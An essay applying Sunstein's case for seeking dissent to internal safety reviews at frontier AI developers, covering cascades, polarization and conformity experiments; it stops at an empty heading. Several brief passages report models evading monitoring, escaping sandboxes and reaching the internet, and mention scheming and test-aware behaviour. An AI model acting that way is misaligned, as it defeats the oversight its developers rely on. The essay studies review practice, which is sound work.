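# Sunstein's case for seeking dissent, applied to internal safety review at frontier AI developers

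## What Sunstein claims and what an internal safety review decides

Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar at Harvard Law School who has written for decades about why groups of sensible people make bad decisions. In *Why Societies Need Dissent* (2003), he argues that companies, legislatures and presidents are likely to blunder unless they encourage people to say what they know. He thinks institutions should seek out disagreement rather than merely tolerate it.

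Sunstein's advice to seek dissent might apply to decisions at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In an internal safety review, staff assess the risks before the company trains a new model, uses it internally or releases it, and someone senior decides whether to go ahead. If an employee doubts the assessment but keeps quiet, the company decides without information it could have had. It is an open question whether Sunstein's argument holds for these reviews, since much of his evidence comes from juries, judges and governments.

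### The argument for seeking dissent

Sunstein starts by observing that following other people is usually sensible. *Conformity and Dissent* (Sunstein, 2002), a working paper that preceded the book, gives two reasons: what others do carries information, and most people want others' good opinion. But the follower's own information never reaches the group. In the book, Sunstein makes the strong claim that if members of a crowd do not reveal what they know, "errors and even disasters are inevitable".

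Calling error "inevitable" goes too far, because a group that loses information can still reach the right answer by luck, or the missing facts may not matter. It is more defensible to say that such a group errs more often than it needs to. In his own summary of the book, Sunstein says only that the evidence suggests disclosure and dissent are important for preventing errors.

Sunstein defends dissent mainly because it benefits the group, and only secondarily because people have a right to speak. In *Conformity*, a later book quoted by the economics website Econlib, he writes that well-functioning institutions promote dissent "mostly to protect interests of their own". It follows that dissenters are useful for the information they hold, and that someone who objects for the pleasure of it adds little.

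In a September 2003 talk on the book, Sunstein cited the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, said afterwards that he had suppressed his doubts, and others present said they had done the same to avoid seeming too cautious. Sunstein saw a similar problem in a then-recent report on a NASA shuttle disaster. No law had stopped staff from raising safety worries, but the agency's norms made them embarrassed to do so. Both cases are failures that people later investigated. Nobody compiles the meetings in which advisers kept quiet and the plan worked, so these cases show that silence can accompany a disaster, but not how often it causes one.

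Sunstein touched on the technology industry in passing when Andy Fitch interviewed him about *Conformity*. He said that a giant Silicon Valley social-media firm needs to let its people speak up when they sense that a policy is leading the company down the wrong path. He also described running an office in the Obama White House, where his staff began to treat him as the wisest person in the room the day after the Senate confirmed him. They greeted his half-formed views with enthusiasm, so he concluded that he should keep quiet and let them talk first. He acknowledged a drawback to encouraging dissent, which matters for a safety review working towards a launch date. A leader who weakens the pressure to conform gets "a lot of nonsense" along with the useful information, because that pressure also keeps ill-informed people from wasting everybody's time.

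### What people hide

Sunstein takes his vocabulary for this kind of silence from Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist at Duke University. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). The private preference is the one a person would express without social pressure. In a podcast interview, Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), Kuran gives the example of friends who spend an evening watching a film that none of them wanted to see, because each said yes to seem cooperative. They all then tell the host that they had a good time, so they may well watch another film at the next gathering.

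Knowledge falsification means responding to the same kind of pressure by misrepresenting or hiding what one knows. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a graduate student who believes a toxic spill is dangerous but plays down the danger in front of her sceptical advisers.

Knowledge falsification and preference falsification often occur together. Kuran and Sunstein also describe officials dealing with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with a chemical waste dump beneath it. The officials endorse reports of a huge threat to residents although they know of data that make the reports suspect, which is knowledge falsification. They then feign approval of a plan to relocate the residents although they consider it ludicrous, which is preference falsification. A secret ballot would expose the feigned approval but not the data, because it records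 what people want without their reasons.

The difference between falsifying a preference and falsifying knowledge matters for a safety review. An engineer who says she supports a release while privately wanting a delay falsifies a preference. If she also fails to mention that one of the tests ran with a faulty setting, because she fears annoying her colleagues, she falsifies knowledge, and the executive who decides cannot infer that fact from her vote. Kuran and Sunstein also include milder forms, such as suppressing doubt about a report's accuracy, which is probably the form most likely to occur in a meeting about a draft risk assessment.

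Their article deals mainly with scares, in which social pressure led people to exaggerate a danger. The worry about AI developers is usually that staff will understate one. Social pressure can do either: an employee might overstate a risk to stay in good standing with cautious colleagues, but let the same risk pass without objection if everyone were pushing to launch. A company that took Sunstein's advice seriously would also have to welcome the person who thinks a danger is overblown.

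An evaluator may leave a result out of a review because they don't realise it matters or run out of time to write it up. Reassuring people that they can speak freely doesn't prevent these gaps, because social pressure doesn't cause them.

### From a test to a decision

A safety review has several steps, which vary by company. Evaluators test the model, for instance to see whether it could help an attacker break into computer networks. Authors write a risk assessment from the results, and colleagues comment on the draft. An executive decides whether the company goes ahead, and the board of directors hears about the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages from OpenAI's framework that, for example, add an advisory group to make recommendations and let employees request a summary of those recommendations and the test results.

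The written assessment can be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which the case holds. This structure helps readers inside and outside the company find weak points in the argument.

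Detail is lost at each handover. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that the executives who make the decision may have limited technical background, and recommend conveying the level of confidence visually where possible. This is sensible advice, but a diagram will still omit any doubts that nobody recorded.

Their arithmetic gives an idea of how much one such doubt can weigh. They took a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components, and asked how sure one would have to be of each component to be 95% sure of the overall claim. If the components are independent and the argument needs all of them, the probabilities multiply:

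0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each of the seven components needs a confidence of about 99.3%. Suppose one evaluator knows of a weakness in a test and would put a single component at 80%. Confidence in the conclusion then falls to 0.993⁶ × 0.80, or about 0.77, so one person's unspoken reservation raises the doubt from one in twenty to nearly one in four. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure of the argument, and a case with several separate lines of support for the same claim could be less affected. They also doubt that anyone can justify confidence as high as 99.3% in components that involve judgements about the future.

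A wrong approval can give criminals a dangerous capability, or let a model act in ways its developer cannot control. This error can occur when a developer approves internal use as well as public release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points to recent incidents in which models that developers were using internally evaded monitoring, escaped sandboxes (closed test environments) and reached the open internet because of weak internal controls. A review of public release alone would not have covered those uses. A wrong refusal also does harm, because the company loses time and revenue and users go without a model that would have helped them.

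Outsiders are poorly placed to catch either error. The same paper argues that assessing the risks of internal use requires access like an employee's. Pilot assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this kind of independent review is feasible, but they were limited in scope and left out some safety-critical parts of internal use. For now, staff have much of the relevant knowledge, so their willingness to share it matters a great deal.

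### Two meanings of "red team"

AI developers already employ people to look for problems, a practice they call red-teaming. The term covers two jobs. Model red-teaming means attacking a model to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, for example by trying to persuade it to give instructions for a weapon. Decision red-teaming means attacking the argument for a decision, such as the case that a model is safe to release.

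The second job is the older one. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. After the attacks of September 2001, the US military set up formal red teams and trained officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming in AI has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, usually after they are built. They want it to start earlier and to cover organisational structures and incentives too. Their proposal is broader than a decision red team, but it rests on the same distinction between testing a product and questioning the thinking behind it.

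Barrett and colleagues come closest to proposing a decision red team for AI. Their "safety-case red-teamers" would have the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning, and some would come from outside the company because developers have blind spots about their own systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on such an exercise. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developer's intentions. The reviewers held the argument to the standard of rigour a deployment decision demands and found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company.

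Without such a challenge, a safety case can degenerate into what safety engineers call paper safety, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further, arguing that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The paper replies that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Someone still has to be willing to say when that evidence is weak.

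Sunstein's argument applies mainly to decision red teams. A tester who makes a model misbehave has a transcript as evidence, and finding such behaviour is the job. An employee who thinks that a risk assessment does not follow from its evidence often has only a judgement to offer, and has to offer it to the colleague who wrote the assessment. The employee is therefore more exposed to social pressure, though a tester can also soften an awkward result when writing it up. An outside red team solves only part of the problem, because it reads what the company has written and will not find a doubt that an insider kept out of the draft.

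### Three tests

Nobody appears to have published work that applies Sunstein's argument directly to AI developers. The closest is *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which proposes dissent channels for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). It models them on channels at the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy. Applying the argument to company safety reviews must therefore draw on Sunstein's theory, the experiments and voting records behind it, practice in other hazardous fields, and the developers' own rules and history. The argument carries over to the extent that this evidence supports answering yes to three questions.

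1. Do staff hold relevant information that they withhold?
2. Can a procedure bring that information out?
3. Once it is out, does it change decisions?

Withholding is hard to observe because a person who successfully hides a doubt leaves no trace of it. Kuran's best evidence comes from sudden reversals such as the fall of East Germany's government in 1989. Before it fell, East Germans supported the regime almost unanimously in public; afterwards, hardly anyone would admit to having been a sincere supporter. He concedes on Hidden Brain that after such a change it is difficult to tell sincere believers from people who had been pretending. It is similarly difficult to tell whether former employees who recall doubts after an accident had them at the time, so a memo written before the decision is much stronger evidence than a later recollection.

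A formal procedure for dissent can fail to produce any. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using dissent channels, even though most agencies formally prohibit retaliation. So if nobody uses a channel, staff may have no concerns, or they may not trust it.

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes performative when an organisation does not track the findings and act on them. But changing a decision does not always improve it. An executive may weigh an objection and rightly go ahead, or give way to a confident employee who is wrong. Counting reversed decisions can show that dissent has influence, but showing that it improves safety would also require knowing which objections were right. For rare and severe harms, that information may come very late.

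## Why people in a group keep quiet, and when a dissenter helps

People can withhold what they know without being timid or dishonest. Sunstein (2005), in *Group Judgments*, a law review article that followed his book, traces their silence to the same two influences that make people conform: the information in what others say and the wish for others' good opinion. He thinks both can spoil a discussion even among sincere people who treat each other as equals. Because they are rational, members who listen carefully to one another's reasons may leave out their own and make mistakes as a result.

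### Informational cascades

In an informational cascade, people set aside their own evidence because earlier speakers' choices seem to outweigh it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built one of the original models in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They give the example of a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who hears of the rejections has a sensible reason to lean towards rejecting it too, since nobody can judge a paper's quality perfectly. But if the first rejection influenced the second referee, the two rejections together are weaker evidence than they seem.

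The same thing can happen in a safety review. Suppose reviewers must judge whether a model is safe, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. Each reviewer has privately seen different test results, which point to the right answer two times in three. They speak in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence for them. Each gives the answer that seems more likely, and follows her own test results when the evidence is tied.

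A signal of this quality doubles the odds of the answer it favours. If the first two reviewers both say "safe", the odds that the model is safe are 4 to 1. A third reviewer whose own signal is "unsafe" halves those odds to 2 to 1, so she still says "safe". The fourth reviewer can work out that she would have said "safe" whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same 4 to 1 odds and also says "safe" whatever his own signal is, as does everyone after him.

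If the first two reviewers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third is in the position of the first. A cascade therefore starts once one side leads by two announcements. Each pair of reviewers who speak before that point can do one of three things:

- both are right, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and a correct cascade starts;
- both are wrong, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and a wrong cascade starts;
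- they split, with probability 4/9, and the next pair starts afresh.

Splits only postpone the outcome, so the probability that the cascade is correct is:

(4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5 = 80%

Adding reviewers does not improve this figure, because those who join a cascade add no new information. The chance that a cascade has begun is 56% after two reviewers and 96% after eight.

Now suppose that the same reviewers write down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, and the majority decides. The Condorcet jury theorem, which Sunstein uses as his benchmark, states that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For nine reviewers, one adds up the chances that five, six, seven, eight or all nine are right:

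Σ C(9,k) × (2/3)ᵏ × (1/3)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9, = 16,832 / 19,683 ≈ 86%

C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine are right. The same sum gives these figures for other group sizes.

| How the group decides | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 67% |
| Majority of 3 independent votes | 74% |
| Majority of 5 independent votes | 79% |
| Cascade, however many reviewers follow | 80% |
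| Majority of 9 independent votes | 86% |
| Majority of 25 independent votes | 96% |

A long line of reviewers in a cascade is thus about as reliable as five people who vote separately, but its verdict can look far more convincing than it is. Suppose nine reviewers speak in turn, the first two have misleading "safe" signals, and the other seven have "unsafe" ones. All nine vote "safe", although the pooled evidence favours "unsafe" by five signals, or odds of 32 to 1.

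The 80% figure depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume they toss a coin, so the second reviewer sometimes copies the first against his own signal, and cascades start on less evidence. If each signal is right two times in three, their formula gives a correct cascade only about 71% of the time.

The example also assumes that reviewers report the more likely answer, but a safety review may require much more confidence. If reviewers may say "safe" only when they are 95% sure, the first can't reach that level on one signal, so she says "not shown to be safe" whatever she has seen. The second learns nothing from her and does the same. A strict standard therefore doesn't prevent a cascade in this model, but it makes the cascade tend towards refusal, which is the less dangerous error if a wrong approval would do more harm than a wrong refusal.

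The problem arises largely because people hear verdicts without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see all their predecessors' signals. In that second model, a person who goes along with the crowd still adds her signal to the common pool, and a long enough run of contrary signals changes what people do. Similarly, a reviewer who says "safe, although one of my tests went the other way" gives the next reviewer evidence that "safe" alone would leave out.

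### Reputational cascades and pluralistic ignorance

In a reputational cascade, people still believe their own evidence but go along with the group to keep others' good opinion. Sunstein imagines Albert, who says that global warming is a serious problem, and Barbara, who agrees because she doesn't want to seem ignorant or indifferent to the environment. Cynthia goes along to avoid the hostility of both, so David would have to contradict three people. Each person who gives in makes it harder for the next to disagree. The pressure is stronger in a close-knit group, and when the people on the other side have the authority to punish.

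The two kinds of cascade look identical from outside, because in both several people in a row give the same answer, but they need different remedies. Anonymity would help David, who is afraid, but not the third reviewer in the worked example, who sincerely thinks the others are probably right. She would need to commit to a verdict before hearing theirs.

The two kinds also differ in how easily they break. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that an informational cascade is fragile, because everyone in it may sense how little evidence it rests on, and a small amount of new public information can reverse it. Conformity that people enforce through sanctions, they say, tends to become more robust the longer it lasts. So a single awkward test result might change the conclusion of a review in which colleagues have merely deferred to one another, but not one in which they are afraid of a senior manager.

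Pluralistic ignorance is a group's shared mistake about what its members think. Suppose six people at a meeting all doubt a risk assessment, but each hides those doubts and takes the others' silence as a sign of confidence. Unlike a cascade, this can happen without anyone speaking first. The mistake persists because people tend to take others' behaviour at face value. Sunstein suspects that observers usually overestimate how much other people's actions reflect independent information.

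The first person to admit to a doubt in such a group may add no new fact about the model, because the others already share the doubt. But she shows them that they are not alone, which makes it easier for them to speak. Opinion can then seem to change very fast, as it did in Kuran's example of East Germany. Everyone may also doubt the assessment for the same bad reason, in which case their candour would make the decision worse.

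### Group polarization

Group polarization means that like-minded people who deliberate end up more extreme than they began. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) gives the example of opponents of the minimum wage, who are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. Researchers have found the effect in hundreds of studies across more than a dozen countries. It applies to questions of fact as well as value, including how far below sea level the biblical city of Sodom was.

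Sunstein gives the example of a group that rates the likelihood of a terrorist attack in the coming year from zero (no chance) to eight (certainty). If the median member starts at six, the group will usually settle on seven, and if the median is three, it will usually settle on two. This shift can happen without anyone learning anything about terrorism.

The most important of Sunstein's explanations is that group members hear a one-sided set of arguments. If a group leans towards judging a model safe, its members will have thought of more reasons for that view than against it. Each member hears some reasons that are new to her and updates as if they were a balanced sample. Members also shift their stated views a little towards the dominant position to make a good impression. Agreement makes people more confident, which makes their opinions more extreme. All these effects are stronger when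 members identify strongly with the group.

Polarization can make a group more accurate or less, depending on whether it was leaning the right way to begin with, and Sunstein says that no general answer about accuracy would make sense. But polarization does make the group's confidence a poor guide to whether it is right. A review team that starts out thinking a model is probably safe may finish nearly certain because its members heard their own arguments repeated. A team of committed pessimists may become too sure that the model is unsafe. Someone with a different starting view can help either team by adding arguments that its members would not have thought of, even if he changes nobody's mind about the conclusion.

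### Who pays for dissent

Even a person who feels no social pressure may have little reason to speak. Sunstein compares this to a standard collective action problem, in which each person acts sensibly for himself and the group does badly. A lawyer who tells his team something useful gets only a fraction of the benefit of the better decision. If everyone reasons this way, the team hears only some of what its members know.

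Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disclosure is worth a total of 100 to a team of ten who share the benefit equally, and that the speaker would lose 20 in time and goodwill by making it. She would gain 10 and lose 20, so she stays silent, and the team misses out on a net benefit of 80. Her colleagues are free-riders in the sense that they would get most of the benefit of her speaking up without sharing the loss. If earlier speakers have made her doubt that her information is correct, or that it would change the decision, she expects even less benefit.

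This calculation leaves out altruism, as Sunstein acknowledges, and people who choose to work on safety may care a good deal about outcomes that bring them no personal gain. But the gap between private and shared benefit is probably wider in a safety review than in a team of lawyers, because many of the people a better decision would protect are outside the company and will never know who raised the concern. The employee still bears the burden of dissenting, for instance when she has to defend an objection that delays her colleagues' launch.

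### Disclosers and contrarians

Sunstein values dissent for the information it brings, so he distinguishes disclosers, who reveal information they hold, from contrarians, who disagree for the sake of disagreeing. He sees no reason to celebrate contrarians, since their objections give the group no information about the question.

In the worked example, suppose that a cascade has begun with a lead of two, and that one reviewer acts as a discloser, reading out her actual test result instead of following the consensus. Her result changes nothing unless it disagrees with the consensus, in which case the lead shrinks to one. The next reviewer with a contrary result then finds the evidence tied and follows that result, so verdicts carry information again.

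Suppose also that enough reviewers remain for a new cascade to form. When the right answer leads by one, the group ends up right with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 0.8) = 0.933. When the wrong answer leads by one, the probability is 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.533. The discloser's own result is right two times in three, so the group's overall chance of being right becomes:

0.8 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 0.933) + 0.2 × (2/3 × 0.533) ≈ 85%

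One candid person therefore raises the figure from 80% to about 85%, close to that for nine independent votes.

A contrarian would object to every cascade, regardless of her own signal. If her colleagues know this, they ignore her and the figure stays at 80%. But if they mistake her for a discloser, the lead always shrinks to one, and the chance becomes 0.8 × 0.933 + 0.2 × 0.533, which is also about 85%. This is awkward for Sunstein's view, because the contrarian improves the chance without contributing any evidence, by getting the people after her to use their own.

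The contrarian also reopens every review, including the four in five that were heading for the right answer, and she overturns a correct verdict about 5% of the time, compared with 2% for the discloser. She helps only as long as her colleagues believe her. A permanent review group would soon notice that she objects to everything, and would then discount her objections even when she had found a real problem. Sunstein's low opinion of contrarians is therefore better justified for people who work together for years than for a single meeting of strangers.

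### Where the argument stops

The worked example supports Sunstein's point that following others is usually sensible. The third reviewer is right two times in three if she follows the first two against her own signal, and only one time in three if she doesn't. But when she follows them, the group loses her evidence. Four out of five cascades in the example are correct, so a company that treated every unanimous review as a sign of conformity would waste effort on many sound decisions.

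Dissenters can also spread error. A confident objector with a misleading result may start another cascade, and the people who join it will be no more critical than those who joined the first. Sunstein also accepts that silence can help a group that has secrets to keep. AI developers have secrets, such as working methods for getting past a model's safeguards, so they have a reason to limit who hears a concern. A reviewer can still describe the concern to the person who makes the decision.

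A further limit, more important for AI safety, is that Sunstein considers whether people reveal the information they have and sets aside how they acquire it. Dissent of this kind only pools what the members of a group already know. If no evaluator has tested whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, even a perfectly candid meeting will not produce the answer.

Pooling people's guesses can do little when they don't know the answer, even if they have no reason to hide what they think. In a small poll, Sunstein asked members of the University of Chicago's law faculty to guess the weight of the fuel that powers a space shuttle. The correct answer was four million pounds. The median guess was 200,000, and one extreme answer pulled the mean up to nearly 56 million.

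A dissenter can prompt a search by pointing out that nobody has run a particular test. Besides letting her speak, someone must supply the staff, computing power and time to run it. The free-rider problem also applies, because an evaluator who spends a week looking for an unexpected failure is doing work that mostly benefits others.

### What has to be true

Dissent can improve a decision in the way Sunstein describes only if at least one member has relevant information that the others lack. If nine reviewers have all read the same test report and it misleads one of them, it will probably mislead them all. In the extreme case, their majority is no more reliable than a single reader. Sunstein notes that people who share their training or work closely together tend to see things alike. Many safety teams fit this description, although the jury theorem's conclusion can still hold with some overlap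 of this kind.

For encouraging dissent to help, the member must also be withholding the information. If staff already write down and discuss their doubts, encouraging more dissent will mainly produce repetition and weaker objections.

Sharing withheld views helps a group only if those views are better than chance. When people are more often wrong than right, the jury theorem works in reverse, and the majority of a larger group is less likely to be right. If each of nine reviewers were right only one time in three, their majority would be right about 14% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five only about 4%. This could happen if a shared assumption about how models behave misled them all. Candour would then make the group more reliably wrong, and the group would need better tests before more discussion.

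Finally, the information has to reach someone who can act on it. In the cascade model this happens automatically, because everyone listens to every announcement and weighs it correctly. In real organisations, information may have to pass through layers of management. Sunstein notes that investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia also found that dissenting opinions had difficulty rising through NASA's hierarchy. An engineer there could overcome every pressure to keep quiet and tell her immediate colleagues exactly what worried her, but still not change the decision because her warning never reached the people making it.

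## Experiments on conformity, pay and unshared information

In a laboratory, researchers decide what each participant sees, so they can compare what people know with what they say. They can also change one thing at a time, such as whether a participant has an ally or what she is paid for. The results support Sunstein's view that people often fail to pass on good information, though most of the participants were students who had never met.

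### Asch's lines

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one person in each group was a real subject. The others were working with Asch, and on the critical trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The subject spoke next to last. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported that his 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the critical trials, although the task was easy.

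Textbooks usually present this as proof that independent judgment is fragile. Lönnqvist (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that most of the answers were independent. He uses a slightly lower conformity rate of 32%, which leaves 68% of answers unaffected by the group, and some subjects never conformed.

In a safety review, a conformity rate like Asch's is a bigger problem for specialised knowledge than for facts that several people know. Suppose four reviewers have each noticed the same faulty test, and each independently stays silent one time in three. The chance that nobody mentions it is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. If only one reviewer noticed the fault, the chance is 33%.

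When Asch had one confederate answer correctly, conformity fell from 32% to 5%, according to FORRT's *Conformity*, a summary from a group that promotes reproducible research. Subjects' errors still fell to 9% when the dissenting confederate chose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's choice.

This fits the awkward result in the cascade example, where a contrarian helped the group by leading others to use their own evidence. But Asch's subjects could see the right answer and only needed encouragement to say it, so a mistaken ally would be less useful to a reviewer who was unsure what the evidence showed.

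### Do the results hold up?

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, placing each among five confederates. Subjects who received only a flat fee gave wrong answers in 33% of the critical trials, close to Asch's figure. The rate ranged from 10% to 47% across these trials.

Other replications have produced different rates. Franzen and Mader cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%, and Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* mentions a 1980 British replication that found almost no conformity. The effect is real, but its size evidently depends on the subjects and how experimenters run the test.

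Most questions in a safety review are less clear-cut than the length of a line. Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects about Swiss politics, where no answer is correct. 72% of subjects favoured more power for trade unions when the confederates favoured it, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. The average gap over five such questions was 38 percentage points. This suggests that social influence is at least as strong on matters of opinion as on the length of lines. It doesn't mean that 38% of people gave up their own view, since the confederates pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

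Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness had a convincing link with resisting the group. Their short questionnaires may have missed real differences, but the results give a company little reason to think that the clever and confident people it hires will speak up unprompted.

Half of the subjects in Bern earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct line, which lowered their error rate to 25%, compared with 33% for the other half. Earlier studies of payment had mixed results. In one that Franzen and Mader describe, Robert Baron and colleagues (1996) asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, and offered some of them $20 for being among the most accurate. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard.

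Baron's sample was small, but the pattern makes sense. People who badly want to be right will trust themselves on an easy question and other people on a hard one. Judging whether a new AI model is safe is hard, so caring more about the answer might make reviewers defer more to their colleagues.

### When two peers refuse

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s added an authority figure. An experimenter told each subject to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In the best-known versions, about two-thirds of subjects continued to the highest level. In one variation, two confederates posed as fellow subjects and refused to go on. Sunstein reports that 92.5% of subjects then defied the experimenter, though other accounts give 36 out of 40, or 90%.

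The two peers showed the subject that he could refuse and what happened to people who did, but they gave him no new facts about the shocks. Colleagues who openly refuse to endorse a risk assessment might have a similar effect on a doubtful reviewer. However, Milgram measured whether people would stop doing something, not whether they would reveal something that only they knew.

The two-thirds figure is also open to doubt. Lönnqvist reports evidence that many subjects doubted the shocks were real, and that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance. If some subjects continued because they thought nobody was being hurt, the figure overstates how many people would obey when they believed the shocks were real, and so overstates the effect of the two peers.

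### Urns and incentives

Asch and Milgram both had confederates mislead their subjects. In economists' experiments on cascades, people lose information even though nobody lies. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) turned the cascade model into a game with two urns. One urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the other holds two blue and one red. The experimenters choose an urn at random. Each participant privately draws a ball, puts it back and announces a guess about which urn it came from. Later participants hear the guess but don't see the ball.

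A ball therefore points to the right urn two times in three, like the test results in the earlier worked example. Participants earned $2 for a correct guess. In 56 rounds, the early guesses leaned far enough one way to justify a cascade, and one formed in 41 of them.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated this game and then changed what people earned money for. By Sunstein's account, cascades appeared in over 77% of rounds when people earned money for their own correct guesses, in 39% when everyone's pay depended on whether the majority of guesses was right, and in 96.7% when people earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right.

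A hypothetical round with seven people shows why the payment matters. The blue urn is in use, but the first two people happen to draw red balls.

| Person | Ball drawn | Guess if paid for being right herself | Guess if paid for a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red urn | Red urn |
| 2 | Red | Red urn | Red urn |
| 3 | Blue | Red urn | Blue urn |
| 4 | Blue | Red urn | Blue urn |
| 5 | Blue | Red urn | Blue urn |
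| 6 | Blue | Red urn | Blue urn |
| 7 | Blue | Red urn | Blue urn |
| Majority | | Red, 7 to 0 (wrong) | Blue, 5 to 2 (right) |

If the third person earns money only for her own guess, she joins a cascade, like the third reviewer in the earlier example. If she earns money for a correct majority, her guess matters only when it changes the result. Assuming that the others report their own balls, this happens only if they split three to three. Their evidence then cancels out and her own ball is the only evidence left, so she should say "blue".

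Paying people to conform can lead even someone who is certain of the answer to give a wrong one. If agreeing with the majority earns $3 and being right earns $1, someone who knows the urn is blue but expects the others to say "red" earns more by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. Under either of the other schemes, she would have no reason to hide what she knows.

Hung and Plott's comparison is unusually good evidence that incentives affect disclosure, because the task stayed the same while the payment changed. It also supports Sunstein's recommendation in *Group Judgments* that leaders should ask members to improve the group's overall decision rather than to make an individually correct choice. A company would struggle to copy the payment. The experimenters knew which urn they had chosen and could pay people at once, but a developer may not learn for years whether a safety review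 reached the right verdict.

Preventing cascades also improves accuracy less than these percentages suggest. When seven people each report their own ball, the majority is right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for a cascade. Most safety reviews probably also depend on a handful of people with relevant knowledge.

Researchers who have pooled many of these experiments find that participants tend to give their own signal more weight than the model predicts, so their guesses reveal some information that the model predicts will stay hidden. Some of these departures from the model may be due to carelessness. *Payoff Effects in Information Cascade Experiments* (Anderson, 2001) found that people made fewer errors when their earnings depended on their guesses than when they received a fixed fee.

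A more serious limit is that participants may only name an urn, and can't add "I drew a blue ball, but I'm following the others". Reviewers in a meeting can explain themselves this way, so the urn game probably exaggerates how much information they would lose by speaking in turn. The game more closely resembles a form on which colleagues sign "approved" one after another.

### Facts that only one person knows

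Groups also lose information even when their members can talk freely. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided that candidate's good points among the members, so that each saw a better case for someone else. These groups still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the strongest candidate.

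Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a problem whose right answer appears only when group members pool facts that each holds alone. Suppose four reviewers must decide whether to release a model or delay it, and every relevant fact is equally important. All four know the same four facts in favour of release. Eight facts favour delay, but these are divided among the reviewers, two to each. Each reviewer therefore sees four reasons to release and two to delay, although the full count is eight to four in favour of delay. If they begin by stating their preferences, all four will choose release.

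Discussion may not correct this, partly because a fact that many people know has more chances to come up. If each reviewer mentions any fact she knows with a probability of 30%, the chances are:

- for a fact that all four know, 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%;
- for a fact that only one knows, 30%.

After the discussion, a typical reviewer knows her own two reasons for delay and has heard 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 of the other six, for a total of 3.8. She knows four reasons for release, so she still narrowly favours it. Inviting more people doesn't raise the 30% chance that a fact known to only one person will come up, though in a meeting of ten, a fact that everyone knows has a 97% chance.

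*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large difference by psychology's standards. Groups that brought out more of their unshared information made better decisions. Whether they talked face to face or through computers made no difference.

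These experiments are hard to describe in terms of dissent. A reviewer who knows two facts that few others know may still agree with everyone else about the release, so inviting her to disagree won't reveal those facts. Someone would have to ask her what she knows that the others may not, ideally before anyone takes a position.

The researchers designed the problems so that the shared facts would mislead people. Nobody knows how often shared facts are misleading in real decisions. If the facts that only one person knows usually support the same conclusion as the shared facts, failing to mention them does little harm. The omission seems more likely to matter in a safety review when separate teams test different risks and only one team finds a problem.

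### From the laboratory to a review meeting

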